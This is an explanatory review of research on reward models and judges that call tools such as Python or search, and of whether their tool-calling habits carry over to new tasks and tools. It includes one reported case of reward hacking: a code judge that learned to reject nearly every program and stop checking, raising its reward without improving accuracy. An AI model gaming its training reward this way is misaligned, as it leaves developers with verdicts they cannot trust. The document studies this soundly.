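# Whether tool-calling policies learned by reward models transfer to new tasks and tools

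## Reward models that call tools, and what it would mean for the habit to transfer

A reward model is an AI model that scores candidate answers to a question or picks the better of two. Developers use reward models to train language models such as those behind ChatGPT, to pick the best of several drafts, to filter training data and to rank models. Most reward models rely only on what they learned in training and the text they are given. Since 2023, researchers have also built reward models that can call a tool, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter or a search engine, before giving a score. These models learn when and how to check answers with tools by training on a limited set of tasks and tools. Whether the habit carries over to other tasks and tools is mostly an open question, because few experiments have tested it on reward models directly.

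The training data for a reward model usually consists of comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training pushes the model to give that answer the higher score. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, there is a 73% chance that people prefer it, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the purpose of the reward model is to reduce the need for human feedback by supplying rewards that a person would otherwise have to give.

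Some reward models output only a score. Others, called judges, write out their reasoning and then give a verdict, which may be a score or a choice between answers.

### Where memory runs out

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, picking a likely continuation, and a wrong total can look as likely as the right one. Similarly, a program can read well and still fail on an input that nobody ran. Recent facts are out of reach because the training data stops at some date. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds the case where the evidence was never in the text. If an AI agent reports that it has edited some files, the only way to confirm it is to check the files.

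A judge that cannot check facts may judge an answer by how well it reads. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. When simply asked to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time. With a tool that split the answers into single claims and searched the web for each, it chose correctly 81% of the time. The tool helped much less when a longer prompt had GPT-4o write its own answer first, raising accuracy from 78% to 80%. These judges were following instructions and had not been trained to call tools.

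Tool contribution is a model's accuracy with tools enabled minus its accuracy on the same items with tools disabled. It can vary a lot within one benchmark. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B programs written for the USACO programming contests and asked whether each was correct. Before any training on this task, letting the model run code raised its accuracy from 66.4% to 85.6% on the easier problems, but only from 64.6% to 65.3% on the harder ones.

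### One judgment, step by step

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to write and run Python. Their paper, *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, includes an example in which a user asked for a letter to a friend who had recently moved away. The letter had to be in English, entirely in capitals, and contain the letter O at least 40 times. The judge received two answers, A and B.

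The judge first wrote a short plan to check the capitals and count the Os. Its tool call was a Python program that counted the Os in each letter and compared each letter with a fully capitalised copy of itself. An interpreter outside the model ran the program and added the output to the text the judge reads before it continues writing. The program found 58 Os in letter A, which was all capitals, and 60 in letter B, which was not. The judge chose A. If one call is not enough, a judge of this type can repeat these steps with the earlier reasoning, code and output still in view.

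Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was built from, judged the same pair without running code. It counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, passed B's capitals as correct, and concluded that both letters fell short. It then chose B, partly because B had more Os, contrary to its own count. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because TIR-Judge had also gone through training that Qwen3-8B had not. TIR-Judge also had help from its prompt, which described Python as useful for checking capitals and counting letters, so the model did not have to think of this check itself.

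### Four decisions inside the policy

A tool-calling policy is the learned rule behind such a sequence. It determines whether to call a tool, which tool to call, what arguments (its inputs) to send, and how to use the result. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023), which presents an early tool-calling reward model named Themis, lists much the same four decisions. A model can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right, although most of the evidence for this comes from task-solving models, which use tools to answer questions or complete tasks rather than judge answers.

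Part of the habit is deciding whether to call a tool at all. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested task-solving models with web search on recent events, using direct and indirect prompts. One direct prompt asked whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. The indirect version asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. At high reasoning effort, nearly every configuration answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect requests, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points when each model used its own built-in search. When all the models shared one search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the indirect requests. It ran no search on 23% of them, and poor searching was not the cause of its low accuracy.

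Models also call tools too often. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) documents searches that do not improve the response, and finds that searching makes models worse at declining questions that have no answer. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of a policy's quality. A better measure is selectivity, which is how much more often a model calls a tool when the call helps than when it does not.

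Poor tool choice alone can limit a model's performance. *AgentFlux* (2025) describes an experiment in which small task-solving models named a tool in one step and produced its arguments in another. When a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, took over only the naming step, the score rose from 16% to 60.8%.

The arguments a reward model passes to a tool matter even when it has only one tool. In the letter example the argument was the program, and a program that only counted Os would have returned 58 and 60, both above 40, which would have given the judge no reason to prefer A. Findeis and colleagues had a similar problem with their judges. Early tests suggested that a standard code interpreter did not carry over well to judging maths, so they built a separate maths checker that used the same kind of code execution but had a prompt confining it to validating the mathematics.

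Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave the judges the tool's result directly, so the other three decisions played no part. The judges reviewed answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it, and they saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. With only these texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors. The researchers then added a line from an amendment record that lacked the replacement and so listed the old standard as in force. Gemini's catches fell from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B's from 13 to 0. Presenting the same line as an unverified note restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. A judge that always calls tools correctly could still lose accuracy this way whenever a tool returns something incomplete.

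Published error counts do not always separate the decision whether to call a tool from the choice of which tool to call. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for task-solving models, puts a wrong tool and a missing call in the same category. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) separates them and reports 81 failures over whether to call, of which 59 were missing calls and 22 were needless ones. In most of the 81, the agent failed even though the correct tool had been suggested to it at that point.

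### How a judge learns to call tools

Developers train these policies in two main ways, often one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example transcripts, often from a stronger model, that include tool calls. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that earn a high reward, which here depends mainly on a correct verdict. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenReward* that imitation limits a judge to fixed patterns, while reinforcement learning lets it discover its own strategies. They reward a correct verdict and add a bonus for choosing a suitable tool, but only when the verdict is right.

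That argument has an obvious weakness, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward on the training set. Deng and colleagues saw this happen in a trial run where they rewarded a code judge only for its verdicts. Because 85% of the programs in its training data were faulty, the judge could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one and its reward rose, while its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. For the final version, the researchers gave a reward of only 0.05 for a correct rejection and 0.75 for an input that made the program fail.

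### Three kinds of transfer

Domain transfer means using a familiar tool well on kinds of tasks that were absent from training. For example, a judge might learn to run Python on maths solutions and then use it to count the Os in a letter to a friend. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports a possible case, in which a tool-using verifier (a reward model that checks solutions) also did well on competitive programming and on questions that require several linked facts. High accuracy on a new benchmark may come from better reasoning rather than better tool use, and measuring the model's tool contribution on the same benchmark would help to separate the two.

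Tool transfer means using a tool that was absent from training. Suppose a reward model was trained only with Python, and its users now give it a search engine. If it looks up who is mayor of Paris before it scores an answer about the city's government, its tool-calling policy has transferred to a new tool. To do this, the model has to identify missing information that a search can provide, and write a query instead of a program.

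An interface change is smaller. The tool does the same thing, but its name, description, argument format or output format changes. For example, the Python interpreter might be renamed "run_code" and take the program inside a structured data field. None of this affects whether a check is worth making, so a judge that stops checking after a tool is merely renamed has probably tied its policy to surface details. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) made such an interface change when preparing training data. They replaced function and parameter names with random strings, without changing the meaning, so that the models generating their examples could not recite calls from memory.

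### Calling tools and scoring tool calls

Agarwal and colleagues' ToolRM is a "tool" reward model in a different sense. It reads a user's request, a list of available functions and another model's call, then scores that call without calling any tools itself. In one test item, the wrong call sets the number of players to 5 when the request requires 6. The models in *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also grade other models' tool calls and are also named ToolRM, but the two projects are unrelated.

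A reward model may have to recognise a good tool-calling policy in another model. The grading prompt in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), for instance, covers whether an agent called tools when, and only when, it needed them. But grading other models' calls well is no evidence that a reward model would make good calls itself, let alone with a new tool. Direct evidence of that can only come from reward models that call tools themselves.

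### Why transfer matters

A judge's developers choose its training prompts, but not everything that others will later use it to grade. You et al. list comparing models, providing reward signals for reinforcement learning and filtering synthetic data among the uses of judges' verdicts, and each can involve prompts unlike those in training. The answers also change, because a language model's writing gradually shifts as it trains. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that developers can refine the reward model during that training with further human feedback.

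A judge's mistakes can also spread to the model it trains. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 reinforcement learning runs that trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In one setting, the 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that the model in training answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these twelve correct answers. On new questions, the trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals that it could name before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had retained the answers. In another comparison, changing only the verdicts on the twelve answers, by hand, moved the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

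A grader's information about individual answers hardly transferred to new questions. Even graders that had the answer key or were far stronger than the model being trained added only about one corrected answer per hundred.

The paper's judges had no tools and answered only yes or no, so the link to tool-calling judges is an inference. A judge that fails to check one whole kind of prompt is likely to make errors that cluster on that kind, and clustered errors are the ones that spread in the paper's runs.

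## A general skill or remembered patterns: what each explanation predicts

A judge should call a tool when the call is likely to improve its verdict by more than the call costs. Let p₀ be the judge's chance of a correct verdict without the tool, p₁ its chance with the tool, V the value of a correct verdict, and c the cost of the call in money, time and computing. The ideal rule is then:

call if (p₁ − p₀) × V > c

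*ToolGate* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with images, describes the decision the same way and cites a 1966 paper by Howard on the value of information. The table below applies the rule to invented numbers, where a correct verdict is worth 1 and each call subtracts 0.02.

| What the judge has to check | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Gain minus cost | Call? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
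| A hard sum, with a calculator | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.36 | Yes |
| A famous fact, with a noisy search engine | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.04 | No |
| A matter of taste, with either tool | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 | No |

Without calling a tool, the judge is almost always right on the question about a famous fact, and a misleading search result can make it change a correct verdict. It is wrong 30% of the time on the question of taste, but no tool can correct those errors, so uncertainty alone is not a good enough reason to call one.

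*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's need for help from a tool's utility. A model needs help with a question if it does badly on its own, so need depends only on the model and the question. Utility also depends on the tool, because it is the model's score when it has to use the tool minus its score without it. Utility can never exceed the room for improvement, so a model that already answers perfectly gains nothing.

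Their results for task-solving models suggest that the famous-fact case is common. GPT-OSS-120B described 500 entities taken from real chat logs, once without web search and once with it. Of the 350 descriptions that scored low or middling for factual accuracy without search, 44% improved with it, while 32% of the 150 that scored high got worse.

### How a remembered rule can match the ideal one

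Suppose half of a judge's training examples are hard sums written in digits, and the other half are questions of taste that contain no numbers. The ideal rule is to use the calculator only on the sums. A much simpler rule, to use the calculator whenever numbers appear, produces the same calls. Both rules earn an average of 0.83 after the penalty for calls, so the training reward provides no basis for learning one over the other.

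Suppose the judge moves to answers about history. Half of them add up casualty figures written out in words, which the judge finds as hard as any other difficult sum. The other half give the year of a famous battle, which the judge gets right 97% of the time with or without a calculator. The ideal rule earns 0.965 on this mixture. A judge following the number rule doesn't use the calculator on the casualty sums and uses it needlessly on the years. It earns 0.775, slightly less than the 0.785 it would earn by never calling a tool.

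Real training recipes contain cues of this kind. Hu and colleagues train on three kinds of question with three search tools and reward use of the "correct" tool. Their system prompt assigns research questions to one search tool and everyday questions to another. Xu and colleagues give format credit on safety and general helpfulness prompts only when the judge calls no tool, and they use separate prompt templates with and without Python. A judge can meet many of these requirements by recognising the type of question, without estimating whether a check would help.

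These shortcuts are sensible for a developer, since few safety prompts call for a Python program. They fail on exceptions, such as a general request for advice that also sets a strict word limit.

The reward can instead depend on the individual question. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains a task-solving model to use visual tools, compares how many attempts at each question are correct with tools and without them. A correct answer that uses a tool without errors then earns a bonus of 0.5 on questions with strong evidence that a tool is needed, 0.2 where the evidence is weak, and nothing on ordinary questions. This is closer to the ideal rule, but a model could still learn some surface feature that the bonus questions share, so we can't tell from the reward design alone what the model has learned.

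### The skill may have come from the base model

Developers build a judge by further training a language model, called the base model. The third explanation is that the base model could already identify when a check was worthwhile, and judge training did little more than make it run the check in those cases.

Some evidence for this comes from task-solving models. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's hidden state (its internal numbers) at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model needs a tool. Using it to control calls removed unnecessary ones while preserving accuracy on hard tasks. Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on hidden states. For most of their open models, these predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the model's own statements about whether it needed help.

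The classifiers for utility were much less reliable. A base model may therefore contain good information about gaps in its knowledge but poor information about how much a particular tool would help. The ideal rule requires both, so the model could still learn from judge training how useful a tool would be.

Results from untrained judges are mixed. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same Python tool as their trained judge. When it compared pairs of answers, its average accuracy on the PPE Correctness benchmark barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.7%, and its accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench fell from 61.3% to 52.5%. These results are hard to explain if the base model already had the skill. However, Deng and colleagues found that the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained 19 points from running code on easier programming problems before any judge training. The third explanation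 may be right for only some base models.

### Measuring tool contribution and selectivity

Separating the explanations requires two measurements. The first is tool contribution, the judge's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. The second is selectivity, which as a formula is:

selectivity = (share of items with a call, where a call helps) − (share of items with a call, where it does not)

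Selectivity ranges from 1, for a judge that calls a tool in exactly the cases where it should, to −1, for a judge that calls one in exactly the cases where it shouldn't. The invented example shows why both numbers are needed.

| Rule | Tool contribution in training | Selectivity in training | Tool contribution on history | Selectivity on history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal rule | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
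| "Numbers, so calculator" | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always call | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

A judge that always calls its tools gets the full tool contribution on both the training domain and a new one, without having learned when to call them. A positive tool contribution on a new domain is therefore not enough to show a general skill.

A tool's measured contribution also depends on how the experimenter disables the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied task-solving models that could crop an image and zoom in. Qwen3-VL scored 61.2% with the tool, 53.0% when the researchers removed the tool and its description from the prompt, and 40.0% when they left the description in place but blocked the calls. The tool's contribution is 8.2 points by the first method and 21.2 by the second. The first is the fairer measure because the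 second includes the drop in score caused by offering the model a tool it can't use.

To calculate selectivity, an experimenter has to know which items a tool call helps with. An ordinary run cannot show this because, as *ToolGate* notes, the model either makes the call or skips it, so the other outcome stays unknown. Wu and colleagues therefore run every item once with the tool forbidden and once with it required, then observe what the model does when it has the choice.

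*OpenVLHarness* (2026) takes a weaker approach. It compares about 123,000 runs of visual agents with runs of the same models on the same questions without tools. The agents chose where to call tools, so the paper treats its per-tool results as correlations. Such data cannot show what would have happened if an agent had made a call it skipped.

One run with the tool and one without are also too few when the judge's verdicts vary between runs. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time on a matter of taste, with or without the tool. If the two runs are independent, the verdict will be wrong without the tool and right with it on 0.30 × 0.70 = 21% of items by chance. The tool will appear to do harm equally often. Repeating each item several times under both conditions reduces this noise.

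### A test that separates the three explanations

The test varies whether the domain is familiar or new, whether a check is helpful or useless, and whether the tool is original or changed, which gives eight combinations. In the table below, the original tool is the calculator from training, and the changed tool is the same calculator with a new name and input format.

| Domain | Tool | Item | Does a check help? | General skill | Number rule |
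| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Original | Hard sum in digits | Yes | Call | Call |
| Familiar | Original | Matter of taste | No | No call | No call |
| Familiar | Changed | Hard sum in digits | Yes | Call | Call only if the rule ignores the tool's name |
| Familiar | Changed | Matter of taste | No | No call | No call |
| New | Original | Casualties added up in words | Yes | Call | No call |
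| New | Original | Year of a famous battle | No | No call | Call |
| New | Changed | Casualties added up in words | Yes | Call | No call |
| New | Changed | Year of a famous battle | No | No call | Call only if the rule ignores the tool's name |

In the familiar domain with the original tool, the general skill and the number rule lead to the same behaviour. A test on held-out examples from the training domains covers only this case, so it can't distinguish them. Adding very easy sums, such as 12 + 7, would help because only a judge following the number rule would use the calculator on them.

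The new domain separates the two explanations most clearly, provided it includes both items that need a calculation and items that don't. If every history answer needed one, a judge that always called the calculator would score as well as a judge that recognized when to call it. The changed-tool cells test whether the patterns the judge remembers include the calculator's name or input format.

If the base model already had the skill, both it and the trained judge should match the general-skill column in all eight cells. Telling these two explanations apart therefore requires running the whole test before and after judge training. The base model's prompt should include a few correctly formatted calls, since otherwise it may fail only because it doesn't know the format. If selectivity in the new domain is much higher after training, the base model cannot be the whole explanation.

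A harder version of the test replaces the calculator with a different tool, such as a search engine. The experimenter then has to work out again which checks help, because that depends on the tool. A search engine does little to help check a sum whose figures are all given, but it may help find the date of an obscure battle.

The results could partly support both explanations. A judge might use the calculator it trained with well in new domains but fail with any other tool, which would be domain transfer without tool transfer. Judge training might also improve a skill that the base model already had in a rough form.

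### Why accuracy on a new benchmark cannot decide

Better reasoning can raise a model's benchmark score even if its tool use doesn't improve. Ma and colleagues found something close to this in task-solving models. They trained Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with reinforcement learning on about 15,000 image questions and tested them on six benchmarks throughout training, with and without the zoom tool. Changes in accuracy without the tool made up about 70% of the total measured change for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL.

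Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose both with and without the tool, but it rose faster without it, so the tool's contribution shrank. Training the same model with no access to the tool produced almost the same final accuracy without tools, 67.8% compared with 68.1% after training with the tool.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual problems given to two task-solving agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to process images. In one case, an agent had to name the material of a glove in a photograph, and its code only reloaded the photograph. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

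The researchers compared each agent with two alternatives that had no tools: the same agent with code forbidden, and a separate model trained only to reason in text. At least one alternative solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. This overlap is larger than it would be with a single alternative, because a problem counts if either one solves it. But the direct comparison with the code-free agent also shows no net gain from tools for DeepEyesV2. Among the items where it called a tool, it corrected a wrong answer on 9.3% and lost a right one on 9.4%.

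Guo and colleagues also edited the agents' transcripts before the final answer. On photographs of real scenes, they kept DeepEyesV2's tool call but replaced the result with an empty placeholder, and the correctness of the agent's answer stayed the same on 90.0% of items. When they kept the result and removed the call, it stayed the same on 82.8%. For this agent, making the call seems to have mattered more than the result. Thyme's answers depended more on the result than on the call, though the difference was tiny on these photographs. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) cites a separate audit by Shao and colleagues, in which replacing the returned image with a placeholder did not reduce overall accuracy.

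These are all vision models that answer questions, and a judge that runs a program to count letters may depend much more on the program's output. Still, the results show that a model can call a tool and score well without the call causing the high score.

### A proposed mathematical guarantee

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about how much worse a tool-calling policy can perform on a new distribution of prompts. The theorem concerns task-solving models that handle images and text. It is meant to explain results such as those of Visual-ARFT, an earlier project in which training with tools raised a model's score on an unfamiliar text benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA, from 24.7 to 54.0.

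Let V_S be the policy's average reward on the distribution that supplied its training prompts, and V_T its average reward on the target distribution. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|V_T − V_S| ≤ R√(2·KL(T‖S)/n) + R·D·√(d·log(n/δ)/n) + 2R·D/√G

R is the maximum reward, n the number of training prompts, and G the number of attempts the model makes at each prompt during reinforcement learning. D is the cap on tool calls. The effective dimension, d, measures how complex the trained policy is. KL(T‖S) measures how much the distribution of target prompts differs from the distribution of training prompts. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when the target includes prompts that could never occur in training.

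The theorem assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the number of nested tool calls never exceeds D. It also assumes a fixed set of tools, each of which always returns the same output for the same input. This last condition holds for a calculator but not for a live search engine.

The cap on calls multiplies the second and third terms, so allowing more calls should loosen the guarantee. With a maximum reward of 1, a cap of three calls and 16 attempts per prompt, the third term alone is 1.5. The two average rewards can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out at that setting. Reducing the third term to 0.1 would take 3,600 attempts per prompt.

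The predictions reported for the paper's own experiment cannot have come from this bound as printed. In a synthetic environment, Adams and colleagues report that the predicted gap falls from 0.093 to 0.062 as the cap rises from one call to three. They attribute the fall to a lower effective dimension, which halves relative to the model's size. But halving the effective dimension d while tripling the cap D would make the second term about 2.1 times larger and triple the third. Even with 64 attempts per prompt, the most they try in another experiment, the third term would be 0.75 for a maximum reward of 1, far above the predicted total of 0.062.

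A more basic problem is that the first term, which is supposed to cover a change of domain, is divided by n. This penalty therefore shrinks as the training set grows, even though the theorem allows any target distribution. But more sums in digits, for example, would not change how the number rule handles casualties written in words. The general inequality behind the proof has no such division, and the proof adds it without justification.

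If the target domain made up 10% of the training prompts, KL would be 2.3. Without the division, the first term would then be 2.1 times the maximum reward, which again rules nothing out. With the division and 10,000 training prompts, it would be only 0.02 times the maximum reward. For a domain that was entirely absent from training, KL is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Another step of the proof uses n in a standard way, to compare performance on the training prompts with performance on new prompts from the same source. The argument therefore supports, at most, a guarantee for new prompts from that source. It doesn't establish transfer to new domains, and because the set of tools is fixed, it doesn't address transfer to new tools.

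Even a sound bound of this form would not determine selectivity, because it limits only the change in average reward. On the invented history questions, a policy that always calls the calculator has a selectivity of 0 and earns an average reward of 0.955, while the ideal rule has a selectivity of 1 and earns 0.965.

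## Tests of trained reward models on unfamiliar benchmarks

Two reward models that call tools, Themis (2023) and OpenReward (2025), have published scores on benchmarks outside their training data. Neither has a matching score with its tools disabled, so the tools' contribution to those scores is unknown. The remaining evidence comes from how their developers built the training data and from comparisons with reward models that have no tools.

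### How Themis learned to call tools

Li and colleagues built Themis from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model that is very weak by 2026 standards. Themis scores one answer at a time. It first writes a "thought" about what to check, then an "action" that names a tool and gives its input. The tool's result comes back as an "observation". Themis can repeat these steps before it writes a "rationale" that compares the evidence with the answer. A final layer of the network then produces the score.

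In one example, a girl with 100 grapes and 60 strawberries gives a fifth of each fruit to each of two friends. The answer calculates the remaining strawberries as 60 − (2 × 12) = 34. Themis sent all six calculations in the answer to its calculator, which flagged this one, and then rejected the answer in its rationale.

Each training example contains a question, a better answer y₊, a worse answer y₋ and a written record of the checks. The training loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

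L = L_RM + α × [sum over calls of (L_tool + β × L_observation) + ω × L_rationale]

L_RM = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋))

L_RM is the usual loss for a reward model. The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the better answer. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when the better answer scores one point higher.

The part in brackets is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the thoughts, calls, results and rationales in the example records. Li and colleagues set α to 1 for Themis. Setting α to 0 removes the bracketed part and leaves a plain reward model, which they trained on the same answer pairs to serve as a baseline. β and ω are each 0 or 1. Setting β to 0 turns off the learning of tool results, and setting ω to 0 does the same for rationales.

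Themis's training loss does not penalize tool calls or compare the verdict with and without one. Themis learned whether to call a tool by imitating its training examples, so their content matters a great deal.

### One tool for each source of questions

The training set, TARA, has 13,604 answer pairs. For five of the seven tools, Li and colleagues took questions from existing datasets. GPT-4 wrote the thoughts, calls, rationales and many of the wrong answers, and people ran the tools. For the calendar and weather tools, and for questions that need both, the researchers filled in templates such as "What is the {weather} in {city} on {date}?"

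The table below shows the tool paired with each source and the accuracy of the plain reward model and Themis on test pairs from that source. Both models had trained on all of TARA.

| Source of questions | Tool | Training pairs | Plain 7B model | Themis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | Calculator | 877 | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| HumanEval and MBPP, programming tasks | Code interpreter | 486 | 88.4% | 99.5% |
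| MLQA, questions in seven languages | Translator | 1,682 | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| WebGPT Comparison, long-form questions | Google Search | 3,932 | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, factual queries | Wikipedia search | 5,399 | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Date templates | Calendar | 320 | 84.0% | 100% |
| Weather templates | Weather | 476 | 83.5% | 100% |
| Templates combining dates and weather | Calendar and weather | 432 | 81.3% | 99.3% |

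A model can therefore pick the expected tool by recognising where a question came from. This is harmless for some sources, since a maths problem usually needs a calculator anyway, but it is a problem for the two search tools. TARA pairs Natural Questions with Wikipedia search, even though the dataset consists of queries that people typed into Google, and it pairs the long-form questions with Google Search. Either tool could check many of the answers in both groups, so a model has to learn this pairing from the style of the question rather than from what the question needs.

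TARA also seems to contain very few examples in which no tool is called. Li and colleagues write that they mixed in data without tools to teach the model when a call is appropriate. But all eight rows of the table list a tool, and together they add up to 13,604, the size of the full training set. Their filter also discarded records that lacked relevant function calls. Some examples without a call may remain, but the published counts do not show any.

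One of the paper's transcripts looks like a result of this. The question was why people have a fight-or-flight response when staying calm might work better. Themis wrote that the answer contained well-established knowledge and correctly concluded that it didn't need a tool. It then called Google Search anyway, with an empty input, and got back a dictionary entry for the word "none". Themis didn't use the entry in its rationale, and it correctly marked the answer down for not addressing the question. One transcript isn't enough to show that Themis does this regularly.

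Themis was exposed to some failed calls during training, because the researchers blanked out 1% of tool results at random. In another transcript, Wikipedia search returned an error while Themis was checking the claim that the Chinese writing system is called "Standard Mandarin". Themis still rejected the claim, because Standard Mandarin is a spoken language.

### Where the gains came from

Themis scored 93.3% on TARA's test pairs, 17.7 points above the plain reward model's 75.6%. About two-thirds of that lead comes from the translator questions, which make up a fifth of the test. The plain model got only 33.7% of them right, when guessing would get 50%. Some cue in those answers must have misled it, so the lead reflects an unusually bad baseline as well as a useful tool.

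The two search tools account for 69% of the training pairs, but on their questions Themis answered about eight fewer correctly than the plain model, out of 418. It did slightly better with Wikipedia search and worse with Google Search. These two tools also seem the most useful on a general benchmark.

The weather questions may be a poor test of tool use. The plain model has no tools, so it cannot look up the weather in New York on a given day in June 2023, but it still preferred the right answer 83.5% of the time. Li and colleagues generated these questions by going through fixed lists of cities and dates, and they made the wrong answers by altering the right ones. The plain model may have remembered the weather from its training pairs or noticed traces of the alterations. Themis could have done the same.

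Li and colleagues also trained a separate model on each tool. Average accuracy was similar, at 94.2% for the single-tool models and 93.3% for the mixed-tool model. On the 134 Google Search questions, however, the single-tool model answered 102 correctly (76.12%) and the mixed-tool model 87 (64.92%). This difference is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent.

The researchers attribute the drop to the variety of the Google Search data, much of it from Reddit, and to its overlap with other domains. But the plain reward model improved on the same questions, from 65.1% to 72.4%, when it trained on the full mixture. The mixture apparently did not hurt a model that had no tools to choose between.

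The fall is consistent with a model that picks its tool by the type of question, since such a model would do worst where two types look alike. Li and colleagues also report that Themis tended to choose Google Search, although Wikipedia search had more training examples, and they compare this to a human habit. The preference could equally come from confusing the two tools, but the published counts don't show which tool Themis called on which questions.

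There is better evidence that Themis used the results it received. Li and colleagues took cases that it had judged correctly and changed what the tool returned. For a question about the weather in New York, for example, they replaced "Sunny" with "Raining", which made the answer "Sunny" wrong. Themis mostly changed its verdict to match. The paper calls the decrease in accuracy marginal but gives no figure. By contrast, Guo and colleagues' vision agents often answered just as accurately after an empty placeholder replaced the tool's result.

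The altered results cover only familiar tools, and the weather example is one of TARA's own templates. They show that Themis had learned to use results from these tools, which is the last of the four decisions in a tool-calling policy. They don't show whether it would request a result when it needed one in a new domain.

### Themis outside its training data

Li and colleagues trained Themis and two plain reward models only on TARA and tested them on pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of AI replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then trained each model on 500 HH-RLHF examples and repeated the test.

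| Reward model | Before HH-RLHF training | After 500 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, BERT-Large (0.34 billion parameters) | 51.66% | 52.50% |
| Plain, Vicuna-7B | 35.78% | 65.83% |
| Themis | 55.00% | 70.00% |
| Themis without the loss on tool results | 55.83% | 71.67% |

The paper reports 150 pairs, but only one of these eight percentages is possible with that number. Seven match a whole number of correct verdicts out of 120, allowing for rounding. With 120 pairs, Themis's 55.00% is 66 correct verdicts, with a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 64%. Random guessing would get at least 66 right about one time in six. With 150 pairs, the interval is still about 47% to 63%, so Themis's score is not significantly different from chance at either size.

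The 19-point lead over the plain 7B model is much less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from the plain model scoring 14 points below chance. A score that low would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tests of 120 pairs. The plain model consistently favoured the wrong reply, and reversing all of its choices would have given 64.2%, well above Themis's score. Its training on TARA had rewarded accurate and informative answers, so it may have favoured informative replies to harmful requests, where people preferred a refusal. The much smaller BERT-Large model trailed Themis by only about four pairs.

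On HH-RLHF, removing the loss on tool results (β = 0) changed accuracy by one pair in 120. On TARA, it lowered average accuracy from 93.3% to 90.9%, and accuracy on questions that needed both the calendar and the weather tool from 99.3% to 73.5%. Learning to predict tool results therefore helped on the training tasks, especially where one call depended on another, but had no visible benefit on HH-RLHF.

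Li and colleagues interpret the scores after training on 500 examples as a sign that Themis extends to new domains with little extra data. But after that training, HH-RLHF was no longer a new domain. The plain model also gained more from the training, 30 points compared with 15 for Themis, and the remaining gap between the two models is five pairs, less than one standard error.

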